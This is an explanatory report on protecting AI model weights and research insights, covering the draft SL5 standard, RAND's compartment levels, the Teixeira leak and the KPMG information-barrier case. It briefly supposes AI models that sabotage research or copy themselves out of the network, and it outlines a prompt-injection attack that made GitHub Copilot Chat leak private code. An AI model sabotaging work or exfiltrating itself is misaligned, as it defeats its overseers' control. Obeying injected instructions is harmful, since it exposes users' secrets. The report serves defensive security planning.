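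## The SL5 standard for sealing off model weights

Nobody needs to read model weights to use them, so a company can seal them off far more completely than training data. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group named after the highest of RAND's security levels, has been working out how to seal off weights against a hostile state. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the group's first draft, version 0.1, released in March.

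About 100 specialists contributed to the SL5 standard, including security engineers from leading AI companies. The acknowledgments name OpenAI's head of security and Anthropic's deputy head of security, with a caveat that being listed doesn't mean a person endorses everything in the draft. *About the SL5 Task Force and this standard* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) still listed the standard as version 0.1 after an update on June 4. NIST (2026), the US standards body, listed Thiergart on the programme of a July workshop on AI data centres.

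The draft SL5 standard adds to NIST's catalogue of security controls. It covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and vetting programmes, so a company would need many ordinary controls as well.

### The attacker and the target

The assumed attacker is the strongest on RAND's scale, with about 1,000 experts, years to work and a budget of up to $1 billion. Offering 20 employees $10 million each would use a fifth of that budget.

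Thiergart and colleagues had in mind a company close to automating its own AI research. At that stage a model may earn more by doing research in-house than by serving customers, so the company has a reason to keep it off the internet. The company decides which models need this protection. The draft also covers the models' inputs and outputs, as well as research and software that would help a rival build a similar model.

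AI models that try to sabotage research or copy themselves out of the network count as insiders too. Many of the same measures should work against them, but this version of the standard has none designed specifically for them.

### An isolated network in sealed rooms

The protected network has no connection to any outside network, an arrangement called an air gap. It can span several sites, including an office in San Francisco. Traffic between sites passes through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so a flaw in one device doesn't expose the traffic.

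Every computer on the network sits in a "Red Zone", a room built to standards adapted from those for US intelligence facilities. The walls muffle sound and block radio signals, and interlocking doors keep anyone from slipping in behind a colleague. Staff can't bring in wireless devices, cameras or microphones.

An air gap would have blocked the method Linwei Ding used at Google, because an air-gapped computer can't reach a personal cloud account. It would also stop a careless employee from pasting restricted data into an outside chat system, as TikTok's staff did. But people could still remember what they saw on the screen. The ban on microphones covers only Red Zones, so it would not keep a recorder out of an executive conference room elsewhere in the building.

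Training data still has to enter the sealed environment. It goes first to a separate staging area, where software screens it for material that could sabotage a model and people review what the software flags. Someone planted as an annotator at a data contractor could write such material. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that current screening is not good enough against a sophisticated attacker.

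### Weight enclaves and approved code

The weights sit in weight enclaves, isolated parts of the network where systems can access them directly. Each enclave occupies a single facility and has no direct network link to any other. Only work that needs the weights happens there, such as training, running and fine-tuning models, and studying how a model's internal calculations produce its behaviour.

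Suppose a researcher wants to fine-tune a protected model on medical questions. The draft forbids interactive coding inside an enclave, so she can't log in to the machine that holds the weights and try out code until it works, as she might on an ordinary research system. Instead, she writes her program elsewhere on the protected network. The company tests the program and signs it cryptographically, because the enclave's chips won't run it without a signature. The results leave the enclave through a link with a speed limit.

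This stops a planted or recruited researcher, or an intruder with her password, from simply copying the file. The company must worry more about the people who test and sign programs. A corrupt reviewer can approve a harmful program deliberately, and an honest reviewer can approve one by mistake, just as Microsoft's digital escorts could miss a harmful command. Thiergart and colleagues also warn that several approved operations, each harmless alone, might leak data when combined. They suggest having the chips enforce an approved sequence of operations, or combining small operations into larger ones that the company has checked as a whole.

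The rules are looser on the rest of the protected network. AI models can run experiments there in confined environments, using code that has not had a full human review. This avoids holding up research, but it also means people can come across algorithmic insights without entering an enclave.

### How an egress limit slows a theft

An egress limit caps how much data can leave an enclave in a given time. Hardware enforces the cap, so it holds even if an attacker controls the software and nobody notices. The time a transfer takes is the size of the file in bits divided by the speed of the link in bits per second:

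time = size ÷ rate

One terabyte of weights is 8 trillion bits. Copying them out at 1 megabit (a million bits) per second would take 8 million seconds, or about 93 days.

| Speed limit | 1 terabyte of weights | 5 megabytes of documents |
|---|---|---|
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 0.4 seconds |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 40 seconds |
| 25 kilobits per second | About 10 years | 27 minutes |

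A limit of 25 kilobits per second, less than half the speed of a dial-up modem, would slow the theft of model weights to about a decade. An insider could still take a folder of research notes within an hour.

Under the draft, each company has to choose its own speed based on the size of its models and how long a theft must take to be impractical. The times in the table assume that the thief can use the link's full capacity, and a thief sharing it with ordinary traffic would need longer. Compression shortens these times, possibly from months to days, according to *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026).

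An egress limit also works only if the weights are much larger than the legitimate traffic that has to leave the enclave. Suppose each customer of a chatbot receives 5,000 words a day, or about 30 kilobytes. A link of 1 megabit per second could serve roughly 360,000 such customers. A billion customers would need about 2,800 megabits per second, and at that speed a terabyte of weights could leave in 48 minutes.

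The air gap prevents the SL5 network from serving public customers, so a company that sells access to a model over the internet must keep a copy of its weights outside that network, where the draft standard's strictest measures don't apply. In the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) listed whether companies could keep running models for users at SL5 as an unanswered question.

The limit doesn't stop someone from walking out with a storage device. A pocket-sized drive can hold a terabyte, and Brown and colleagues leave such an insider out of their calculations. The draft requires transfers too large for the link to travel on encrypted drives, which makes carrying storage part of normal work. An employee who steals one of those drives can't read it without the keys, so the company also has to control who can use the keys and who is alone with the machines.

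### Two approvals and two people in the room

Dual authorisation requires two authorised people to approve a sensitive action. Each company decides which actions need it, focusing on operations that involve protected models or their keys. For operations on weights, at least one of the two people must be a custodian from the highest personnel tier. The company can enforce dual authorisation by splitting a key so that neither person can use their part alone.

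Two authorised people must also be present in a Red Zone at all times. Someone from the highest tier must continuously escort anyone below it, and the company logs everything the visitor does. Dual authorisation stops one person from issuing a command to export the weights, while a colleague in the room may notice someone plugging in a drive. Door checks only identify who enters, so the company would still need to search people for storage media as they leave.

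Both rules work well against a lone insider, whether disgruntled, planted or bribed. They can also help an employee under threat, who can truthfully tell a blackmailer that nobody can move the weights alone. They fail if two people conspire, or if one approves a trusted colleague's request without checking it. NIST advises organisations to consider rotating approval duties, which makes it harder for conspirators to approve each other's requests.

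### The five personnel tiers

Every job at the company gets a sensitivity level, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for custodians of the weights. Everyone fills in a disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances. The company can check the answers only against sources that private employers may lawfully use.

| Tier | Additional checks | Obligations |
|---|---|---|
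| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Periodic checks of criminal records and accounts | Standard confidentiality agreement and consent to monitoring |
| SenL-3 | Closer monitoring than at lower tiers | Report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Interviews with the employee and with references | Follow dual authorisation rules and report travel |
| SenL-5 | The same interviews, and intensive monitoring of work on protected systems | Follow special rules for custodians and accept restrictions after leaving |

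These checks can reveal an employee with unexplained foreign ties or a growing grievance, but they work less well against people who lie. Ding didn't tell Google about his two Chinese companies, and a planted agent would have references that support a false life story.

The company repeats the screening every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5. Both intervals are longer than the six months in RAND's SL3 benchmark, which is meant to stop much weaker attackers. Continuous monitoring at the top tier partly makes up for this, and it also suspends access when warning signs appear, without waiting for the next scheduled check.

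### Why fewer people should have access

If vetting can't reliably identify a traitor, a company can at least reduce the number of people who could become one. Assume that each person with access has a 0.1 percent chance of betraying the company in a given year, independently of everyone else. The figure is only an assumption, since nobody knows the real rate. The chance that at least one of n people does so is:

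1 − 0.999ⁿ

The chance is about 18 percent a year for 200 people and about 2 percent for 20. Over five years, it rises to about 63 percent and 10 percent, respectively.

With dual authorisation, a thief also needs an accomplice. On the same assumptions, the chance that at least two people turn traitor in the same year is about 1.7 percent among 200 people and about 0.02 percent among 20.

Those last figures are too optimistic because betrayals are not independent. A state that has placed one agent may place another, or have the first recruit a colleague. And a recruiter who knows that only 20 people matter will concentrate on them. Even so, cutting the group from 200 to 20 would reduce the risk of having at least one traitor unless the extra attention made each person about ten times as likely to give in.

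The draft makes such a small group hard to achieve. Every desk with access to the protected network has to be in a Red Zone, and only people at SenL-5 may enter one without an escort. A company with 300 researchers on the network would have to clear most of them to the top tier or supply many escorts. Keeping two custodians in one room around the clock takes 42 eight-hour shifts a week, or more than eight full-time staff before holidays and illness. The company could still let only 20 people move weights, but many more would hold the clearance designed for custodians, and the intensive monitoring would have to cover all of them.

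### Encryption on the chips

The draft requires AI chips that use confidential computing to protect data from the host computer. The weights arrive encrypted, the chip decrypts them internally, and it encrypts the data again before the host computer can read it. Chips also encrypt the data they send one another. Before sending anything to a chip, the sender can require cryptographic proof that the chip is genuine and runs approved software.

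The encryption would stop a data-centre administrator with full control of the host computer, or a technician who taps the cables between chips, but not people who can sign harmful code or authorise the release of keys. Tamper protection is meant to stop someone from opening the chip, and may include erasing sensitive data when the chip detects an attempt. A person at the chip manufacturer could also build in a backdoor that defeats all the other protections, so the draft extends the security requirements to suppliers.

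Chips on sale don't yet meet the requirements. Thiergart and colleagues give the example of Nvidia's Blackwell, whose memory protection depends on a secure area in the host's main processor. Commercial chipmakers also don't claim that their chips resist physical attacks. A 2024 research design, Ascend-CC, removes this dependence on the host, but a company can't add such features to chips it already owns. It has to persuade manufacturers to include them years before delivery, and the draft lists as an open question whether suitable chips will be ready in time.

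### Vetting, distance and other unsettled questions

Thiergart and colleagues describe their tiers as the strongest feasible private imitation of government clearances, and ask whether that is enough. They mention classified contracts, information sharing with the government, and new legal powers as alternatives. They also leave open how to screen foreign citizens to an equivalent standard, and whether California and Illinois law would allow the monitoring they propose.

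The existing clearance system would not solve this by itself. Thiergart said in 2025 that it was too slow for the AI industry, which relies on many technical staff who are not US citizens. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who co-wrote RAND's 2024 report, proposed that CISA and the Pentagon's counterintelligence agency develop a separate screening process for AI staff. Nevo cited the US nuclear regulator's rules as a precedent for changing employment law for sensitive jobs.

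Training a model across several sites is another problem because the sites must keep exchanging large amounts of data. Sending a terabyte of updates each day would take a link of about 93 megabits per second, which could also leak a terabyte of weights in a day. The draft therefore requires encrypted drives for such transfers. The sites might be able to work separately and exchange drives once a day, but this is speculative, and training across sites may prove impossible under this rule. The task force is asking for evidence on whether anyone can secure long-distance links well enough to relax the rule.

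A company's own security chief would certify its Red Zones, and Thiergart and colleagues question how much assurance this gives compared with government accreditation.

### What AI companies say they do

RAND (2024) urged AI companies to keep all copies of their weights on a small number of monitored systems, give fewer people access, make it harder to extract weights through internal tools and set up insider threat programmes. It judged that companies could do all of this within a year and that none of it was yet widespread. In May 2025, Thiergart said that researchers' laptops sometimes still held weights, where a data centre's egress limit can't protect them.

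Anthropic announced that month that it had adopted more than 100 security controls alongside its new model, Claude Opus 4. They included two-person approval for access to weights, early limits on outgoing bandwidth and lists of approved software for employees' computers. These are milder versions of measures in the SL5 draft, which also includes an air gap. Anthropic's policy covered the threat from ordinary employees but excluded "sophisticated" insiders, the people a foreign service would most want to recruit. It defined this group to include anyone who has persistent access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access.

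Anthropic has since published longer accounts of its risks. A February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 discusses the security of the weights, but its overall argument covers only harm caused mainly by the model's own actions, not deliberate harm by people. Anthropic also began publishing company-wide risk reports, due every three to six months, that cover its security controls. In the August 2026 report, it acknowledged that its measures were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and government-backed hackers using advanced techniques, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). Anthropic added that no leading developer had reached the necessary level.

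The August report also described a case in which people misused models without taking the weights. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and used models outside their assigned work. One of the models, Mythos Preview, was exposed this way for about two weeks. Anthropic closed the route the day it learned of it. A barrier around the weights would not have stopped the contractors, because they only needed to send requests to the models.

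In 2025, Nevo considered the published commitments of Google DeepMind and OpenAI weaker. Google DeepMind planned only SL2 security, which isn't meant to stop insiders, for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. OpenAI had not committed to any concrete security measure or benchmark, even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Nevo was arguing for a large government programme, and companies may do more than they promise in public, but outsiders can't hold them to measures they haven't promised.

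OpenAI more recently said that model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools (ProtoThema, *No one is safe*, 2026). *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has also hired from the CIA as foreign spies target AI companies.

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that security assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. It cited two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, told the Financial Times that neither was fully at SL3. Other estimates are similar. Thiergart thought in 2025 that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and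 moving towards SL3, and *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, puts them at roughly SL3.

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 controls that a company could introduce in six to 12 months to protect against organised crime and insider threats. The weights would still be exposed to an employee with a state's full support.

### Would companies accept the isolation?

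The SL5 measures would slow research, and a company that adopted them alone could fall behind its competitors. Nevo adds that the company bears only part of the harm from a theft, so it has less reason to pay for prevention than society does. Rosen, who favours stronger security, also told the Financial Times that isolating systems and restricting staff access could slow development.

Thiergart raised similar problems in the 2025 talk. Dividing up information as strictly as secret government programmes do would reduce productivity too much, and leading engineers would refuse to move to a data centre in the desert. A sceptic could add that companies under pressure will drop the air gap, keep a few exceptions for convenience and still call the result SL5.

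The draft addresses some of this. Researchers can stay in a city office if the company builds a Red Zone there, and they can try out new code freely outside the enclaves. The task force wants companies to finish preparing by 2028 or 2029, so that they can switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. It isn't asking them to isolate their models now. Automation could also make isolation easier, because a company whose AI models do most of the research needs fewer people at the protected desks.

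These arguments make isolation more plausible for a few internal models than for everything a company develops. They don't remove the competitive pressure, and preparing for isolation is expensive. Nevo estimated that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars and proposed that the government own them, starting with small prototypes that run models but don't train them. The task force planned to build its own prototype data centre with leading AI companies in 2026, according to MATS's *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*.

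Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that AI companies should be required to do much more. A requirement that applied to all of them would reduce the disadvantage of tightening security first, but foreign competitors it didn't cover would keep their advantage. Without a requirement, companies are most likely to adopt the measures that interfere least with research, such as dual authorisation, signed code and shorter access lists. A company that puts off the other measures can't complete them in the six months the task force allows for switching to SL5, because secure buildings and suitable chips take years to obtain.

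## RAND's 2026 scheme for dividing up research knowledge

A weight enclave protects a file that nobody needs to read, but the people who design and train the model need to understand how it works, and they keep that knowledge when they leave work. In their July 2026 RAND report on algorithmic insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make compartments the main defence. Each compartment is a defined body of information with its own list of authorised people, so a recruited or planted employee can give away only part of what the company knows.

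### Why know-how is hard to lock up

Even at SL2, RAND's benchmark for weights requires them to stay on servers and off laptops, which rules out many kinds of theft. Research insights can't be confined to servers. A training recipe, meaning the techniques and settings that let a company train a model with less computing, exists in code on engineers' machines, in a design document, in slides for executives and in the heads of its inventors, and a thief needs to get it from only one of these. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore didn't try to match each type of insight with its own protection.

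An insight's exposure depends on its length, how many people need it, where it exists and whether outsiders can work it out from the product. Compartments can't stop outsiders from learning from the product. For example, once the public could use models that reasoned through a problem before answering, every competitor knew the idea was worth pursuing.

A company could lose a large advantage if its research insights leaked. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months, so the same chips could achieve nearly three times as much as the year before. But an insight's advantage can last anywhere from a few weeks, if others soon find it independently, to several years, so a company doesn't need to guard all its insights equally.

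### Twenty experts and 44 routes

RAND held a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Ten experts attended and ten more contributed in writing. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each, reviewed the literature and collected comments on a draft.

In 2026, RAND listed 44 routes by which an attacker could obtain an insight, 38 of them from its 2024 work on model weights. The six new ones include former employees, spying through windows, hidden microphones, elicitation (steering a friendly conversation towards a secret) and reading over someone's shoulder. In a 2016 experiment at 46 companies, testers who tried to see sensitive information succeeded in 91 percent of attempts, about half of them within 15 minutes.

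The experts judged which classes of attacker could use each route and how well defences would work. The researchers compared the two sets of answers to find levels where the defences looked too weak or too strong. The experts worried most about attackers recruiting, tricking or pressuring people. They thought even amateurs could exploit former employees or exposed passwords.

These ratings are weak evidence of how often a route works. The experts gave yes-or-no answers, which the researchers combined and converted to a five-point scale. If 16 of 20 experts call a route feasible, the high score shows how many experts agreed, not how often the route succeeds. Readers can't check the scores because the appendix that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point to doesn't contain them.

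The panel was also lopsided, with most participants specialising in security or espionage and only one listed under AI research. It was therefore better placed to judge how secrets leak than how much compartments would slow researchers down. The experts strongly agreed that compartments are essential, but people with similar training can overlook the same problems. Nobody has tested the scheme against real spies.

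### Compartments from level 1 to level 5

The insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, correspond to the same five classes of attacker as the levels for weights. Each level includes everything below it. A company must also protect the underlying weights, and it can choose a higher level for them than for its insights.

| Level | How compartments work | Examples of other demands on staff |
|---|---|---|
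| ISL1 | There are none | Confidentiality agreements that cover insights |
| ISL2 | Managers share sensitive research only with teams that need it | Security training and formal exit procedures |
| ISL3 | Each compartment has a code name, a list of members and its own confidentiality agreement, and software enforces the list | No personal devices for research, and random spot checks |
| ISL4 | Each compartment has its own encryption keys, and the most sensitive insights need two people for access | Travel limits, reports of relationships and searches on leaving secure rooms |
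| ISL5 | Nobody works in two of the most sensitive compartments, which have separate facilities and suppliers | Government clearance or an equivalent, no remote work and possibly housing on site |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the scheme with a fictional researcher, Dr. Chen, who helps choose a model's training data. She needs to know how a secret training recipe performs with different mixes of data. Without compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and she downloads it to her laptop.

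At ISL2, Chen's manager passes her request to the head of the recipe team, who sends a summary. At ISL3, someone on the recipe team writes a summary that leaves out the techniques, and it reaches her through a channel that logs the transfer. The monitoring software raises an alert because the two compartments have never exchanged anything before.

At ISL4, two members of the recipe team must approve the request. Chen's copy carries a hidden marker that would identify her if the copy leaked, and her computer restricts the export of anything she writes based on it. An intruder who took over all her team's servers still couldn't decrypt the recipe.

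At ISL5, Chen doesn't know who works on the recipe. An administrator with no access to the technical content forwards her request. Two researchers write the summary, a security officer reviews it, and staff hand over a drive under a two-person rule.

Chen receives a summary at every level from ISL2 up. The higher levels add protection against people who try to take more than they were given. ISL2 is inexpensive and useful against casual leaks, but it depends on managers refusing requests for more access. Encryption at ISL4 enforces the boundary between files, though it can't stop a member of the recipe team from explaining the recipe in conversation. ISL5 forbids such conversations outside approved rooms, but the company would struggle to detect one in a restaurant.

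Moving people between compartments is also difficult. ISL5 calls for a formal review and sometimes a cooling-off period. The cooling-off period helps only if the information loses its value in the meantime, as is also true for a bank analyst who has heard about a merger.

The strictest level also limits some insights to people within one country's clearance system, such as cleared Americans, and rules out routine sharing with foreign staff. Access to a company's best ideas would again depend on nationality. The scheme allows an equivalent verification process instead, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't describe one in detail.

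### A 60-person project, before and after

Suppose a company has 60 people training a new model, and their work depends on 12 valuable insights. It divides them into three compartments:

| Compartment | People | Valuable insights |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 24 | 5 |
| Architecture and training | 20 | 4 |
| Evaluation | 16 | 3 |

A foreign state has planted an engineer, Lena, on the evaluation team. Before the division, she can open the project's shared code and documents and learn all 12 insights. She can see how the data team filters web pages and which design changes reduce the computing needed. She can also read about failed experiments, which would save a rival months of repeating them.

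After the division, Lena has direct access to only three insights, a quarter of the total. To get the rest, the state needs an agent in each of the other compartments. An agent placed at random among the 60 would have had access to about a third of the insights on average. The compartments reduce what each spy can take, but not the chance that the company has hired one.

Lena can still make informed guesses. If the model's mathematics scores jump after the data team delivers a new batch, she learns that the batch worked and roughly what it was for. The model's speed may give her clues about its architecture. An evaluation team is an especially good place for a spy because its job is to find out which of the other teams' ideas work.

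Someone also has to combine the three teams' work. At ISL3 or ISL4, the company could let a project leader and two deputies see everything, which would reduce the number of people who could reveal the whole project from 60 to three. If all three compartments were among the most sensitive at ISL5, even those three would lose that access, and the leader would have to make decisions from summaries.

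Sixty people form 1,770 possible pairs of colleagues. After the division, 1,184 of those pairs, about two-thirds, can no longer discuss their work freely. Much of the daily routine changes as a result:

| Task | Does it need a wall-crossing? |
|---|---|
| A data engineer fixes a fault in the data team's own code | No |
| An architecture researcher runs standard tests on a new design | No, if an automatic system returns only agreed scores |
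| Lena's team asks whether the model fails at tax questions because the data contains too few | Yes, from data |
| A data researcher asks which mix of data suits the new design | Yes, from architecture |
| An architecture engineer investigates a training run that crashed overnight and needs to see the data it was reading | Yes, from data, and urgently |
| All 60 people discuss the week's results | Yes, unless each team meets separately and shares a summary |

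If 60 people each need two wall-crossings a week and each crossing takes an approver 20 minutes, approvals take 40 hours a week, or one full-time job. Requiring a second approver doubles that. Delay is probably the larger problem, since a crashed training run can leave thousands of expensive chips idle while someone looks for the approver.

The company can avoid many of these requests by deciding in advance what information may pass between compartments. An automatic testing service could give the architecture team its scores, and the data team could publish a few agreed statistics about each batch. The remaining requests would be fewer and easier to examine. Monitoring software can flag a person who asks several compartments for information, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count as a warning sign. But evaluators have good reasons to question every team, so Lena's requests would look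 much like her honest colleagues'.

### What the experts disputed

The experts mostly agreed about ISL1 and ISL2. At higher levels they argued over measures that would damage productivity, collaboration or a company's culture. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, both sides generally accepted that security was needed and that strong security would be expensive, but they disagreed about whether the protection was worth the expense.

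People who agree on how much compartments slow research can still disagree about whether to use them if they estimate the chance of theft differently. As a rough calculation, suppose compartments slow a company's research by 10 percent, or 1.2 months of progress a year, and a successful theft would advance a rival by 12 months. If the company cares only about its lead over that rival, compartments are worthwhile when they cut the yearly chance of such a theft by more than 10 percentage points, for instance from 30 percent to below 20. Someone who thinks the chance is only 5 percent without compartments would reject them. No one has good figures for either the slowdown or the chance of theft.

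That calculation leaves out the harm a theft can do to people outside the company and the advantage that competitors with looser security gain whether or not a theft occurs. SL5's isolation also raises both problems.

The experts also disagreed about physical security, and their backgrounds influenced their views. Some from traditional cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and rooms shielded against radio signals were necessary or worth the money. Most from the intelligence world considered these measures essential for defending against a foreign state.

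The intelligence specialists have some historical support. In 1945 the Soviet Union gave the US embassy in Moscow a carved wooden seal with a listening device inside, which Americans didn't find until 1952. The device had no power source of its own and worked when someone outside directed a radio signal at it, so a shielded room could have defeated it. In 2004, however, Australian agents posing as aid workers planted microphones in East Timor's cabinet room while renovating government offices. Vetting the workers and searching the room would have been more direct remedies than shielding. A search was also the more direct remedy for the recorder in OpenAI's conference room.

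A company could reasonably start with searches, a ban on personal devices in sensitive meetings and screens that face away from windows. These measures cost little and also work against amateurs. Shielded buildings make sense only for insights valuable enough to attract a state's technical specialists. But they take years to build, so a company has to decide whether to build them before it knows which insights will be that valuable.

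### AI assistants that cross compartments

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an internal coding assistant with access to the whole codebase may reveal compartmented material to employees who are not authorized to see it. In the invented project, Lena might ask for help with a slow test and receive a suggestion based on the architecture team's secret code. This could happen without a break-in because the assistant has wider permissions than she does.

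Attackers can also exploit an assistant deliberately. In 2025, security researchers showed how hidden instructions could make GitHub Copilot Chat, a commercial coding assistant, leak source code and passwords from a victim's private projects. The attack shows the danger of giving an assistant broad access, though it involved outsiders rather than colleagues on the other side of a barrier.

The remedy depends on how the assistant gets the secret information. If it searches the company's files each time someone asks a question, the company can limit the search to files that person may open. If the company trained the assistant on those files, the information is in the model's weights and file permissions no longer help. The company then needs a separate assistant for each compartment, or one trained only on material everyone may see.

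RAND's scheme partly addresses the risk that AI models and assistants will spread research insights. ISL2 requires a review before anyone trains a model on insights, and it requires the resulting model to stay inside the same security boundary as those insights. ISL4 bans assistants that send code to outside vendors. That ban protects the company from its vendors, but an assistant running only on the company's own machines could still carry an insight from the data team to the evaluation team.

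AI agents that do research by themselves make it harder to keep knowledge in separate compartments. An agent that cleans data one day and redesigns the architecture the next is in effect working in two compartments. Pistillo and colleagues argue that government insider risk policies and detection programmes have yet to adapt to AI models. A company that applies ISL5's staffing rule to people should also apply it to agents, giving them separate accounts, memories and logs for each compartment. The company would then lose some of the benefit of an agent that can see connections across the whole project.

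### Jack Teixeira's access to secrets

The US government has used clearances and compartments for decades, and people who want stronger security at AI companies often cite them as a model. Jack Teixeira's case shows that such a system can fail even when everyone inside has passed a background check.

Teixeira was a junior computer specialist at an Air National Guard base in Massachusetts. In June 2021 he received a top-secret clearance that included access to "sensitive compartmented information", a category meant to have extra restrictions. The FBI believed that he began posting secrets on Discord, an online chat platform, as early as February 2022. Around January 2023 he switched from retyping text to posting photographs of documents, some of which showed troop locations in an ongoing war. The FBI arrested him on April 13, 2023, and he pleaded guilty the following year.

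He needed access to a top-secret network to maintain it, but that access also let him read intelligence he didn't need to see. According to the Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023), some personnel believed that anyone with a clearance and an account could look at whatever they found. Official guidance added to the confusion because it mostly made need-to-know the responsibility of the person handing over a secret, and there is no such person when people open files on a network themselves.

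His unit made this worse by giving its computer staff weekly intelligence briefings, under the slogan "know your why", to show them why the network mattered. The briefings contained more secret information than the staff needed, and made it harder for colleagues to question someone's interest in intelligence.

Working conditions gave Teixeira further opportunities. At night, members of his three-person crew could spend hours alone in parts of a building full of secret material. No system monitored what they printed. He took documents home to photograph because he worried someone would notice him copying them at work.

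### Colleagues who noticed and didn't report

Colleagues did notice his behaviour. The Air Force Inspector General identified four incidents:

| Date | What colleagues saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| July or August 2022 | Teixeira viewing intelligence on top-secret sites | Told his supervisor, who made no written record |
| September 15, 2022 | Teixeira copying intelligence onto a sticky note | Told him to shred it but never checked, and wrote a memo |
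| October 25, 2022 | Teixeira asking detailed questions at a briefing and citing apparently secret facts | Ordered him to stop his "deep dives" and wrote another memo |
| January 30, 2023 | Teixeira viewing intelligence again | Wrote a third memo and later gave security officials a much milder account |

Three people in his supervisory chain knew they had to report such incidents to security officials and deliberately withheld the full details. Some feared the officials would "overreact". Others in the wing wrongly believed that telling a supervisor was enough. The Air Force Inspector General concluded that the leaks might have ended several months earlier if any of the three had reported what they knew.

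Nobody told Teixeira's unit about some negative information that investigators had also found during his background check. It wasn't enough to deny him a clearance, but it could have led to closer monitoring. If the unit had known, it might have acted faster when the later warnings came.

Defense One (2023) reported that the Air Force disciplined 15 people, from a staff sergeant to a colonel. The wing's commander, Colonel Sean Riley, lost his command, according to MPR News' *The Air National Guard disciplines 15 members* (2023). These penalties give other commanders a reason to pay attention, but they came months after the secrets were public.

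### What a lab should change before copying clearances

The government trusted Teixeira enough to clear him, but his clearance didn't determine which documents his job required. An AI company that vets its researchers and then lets them browse every project would repeat the mistake. It should require vetting before a researcher joins any compartment, and a separate reason for access to each one. The SL5 draft's personnel tiers also grade people, so a company that adopts them still needs a separate access list for each compartment.

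The lists have to apply to administrators too. At ISL3, software would block an ordinary employee outside the compartment from opening a file, but an administrator might get around it. ISL4 protects better against someone in Teixeira's job, because separate keys and operating system controls can let an administrator repair a machine without reading its contents. Print controls and exit searches would have made it harder for him to carry documents home.

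AI companies may find "know your why" briefings the hardest habit to avoid, because researchers expect to hear about one another's results and a company-wide talk about a promising method can seem good for morale and science. The speaker can explain what a new model does without revealing the technique behind it. Withholding the technique means losing some of the chance discoveries that come from open discussion, and companies should weigh that loss for each talk.

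Companies should design reporting as carefully as they design access controls. Employees should know which security officer to contact, and that officer should be outside the suspect's management chain. The first response should be mild enough that employees don't fear ending a colleague's career by reporting a minor lapse. A company could start by checking the person's recent file access and temporarily removing access they don't need. It should also tell the officer about relevant concerns from vetting, without giving managers every detail of an employee's private life.

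The case is an easy test for a barrier in some respects. Teixeira posted to an online chat group, and investigators haven't described him as an agent of a foreign state. He asked conspicuous questions in front of his superiors and kept going after they told him to stop. A trained agent would probably stay quiet and read only files that seemed relevant to the job, so colleagues would have much less to report.

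## Who checks that an AI company's barriers work

Outsiders usually have only an AI company's word that its access lists, vetting and compartments protect its weights. English judges faced a similar problem in 1998, when KPMG asked them to accept that its new information barrier would protect Prince Jefri's secrets. They applied a strict standard of proof, which is useful for judging the rules that now cover AI companies.

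### What KPMG had to prove

KPMG's barrier was better than its loss in court suggests. The House of Lords' judgment in *Prince Jefri Bolkiah v. K.P.M.G (A Firm)* (1998) records that about 168 of the firm's people had worked for the prince, and that KPMG put some 50 people on the new investigation, including 11 who had worked for him before. The London team had its own room in a separate building and its own file servers. KPMG's solicitors interviewed everyone on the new project, and all of them swore they held none of the prince's confidential information. The solicitors also got assurances from 146 people who had worked on the earlier projects, but couldn't trace another 23 who had left the firm.

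The Lords still ruled against KPMG. Lord Millett objected that the wall was improvised and that it stood inside a single department whose many staff rotated between projects, according to CMS Law-Now's *House of Lords rule on the inadequacy of Chinese Walls* (1999). Accountancy Age reported that he wanted the separation to extend even to dining areas.

The burden of proof was on KPMG. According to The Independent's *Tuesday Law Report*, a court should intervene unless it is satisfied that there is no risk of disclosure. The risk must be real but need not be substantial. Mondaq's *The Great Wall of China or the Walls of Jericho* explains that taking reasonable steps is not enough, because a firm's duty is to keep the information confidential. American broker-dealers face a lower standard, since Section 15(g) requires only policies "reasonably designed" to prevent misuse.

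Lord Hope justified such strictness by arguing that after a leak it may be very difficult to prove how the information got out and who received it, so everything is likely to depend on the measures already in place. That applies even more to model weights, because a thief can copy them without removing the original and run the copy abroad.

A barrier built for one case can meet the standard if the firm builds it promptly and well. The High Court later refused to stop the law firm Simmons & Simmons from acting against a former client, according to CMS's *High Court refuses to restrain city firm from acting against former client*. The judge found that the firm had set up an effective barrier as soon as practicable, and gave considerable weight to its solicitors' statements.

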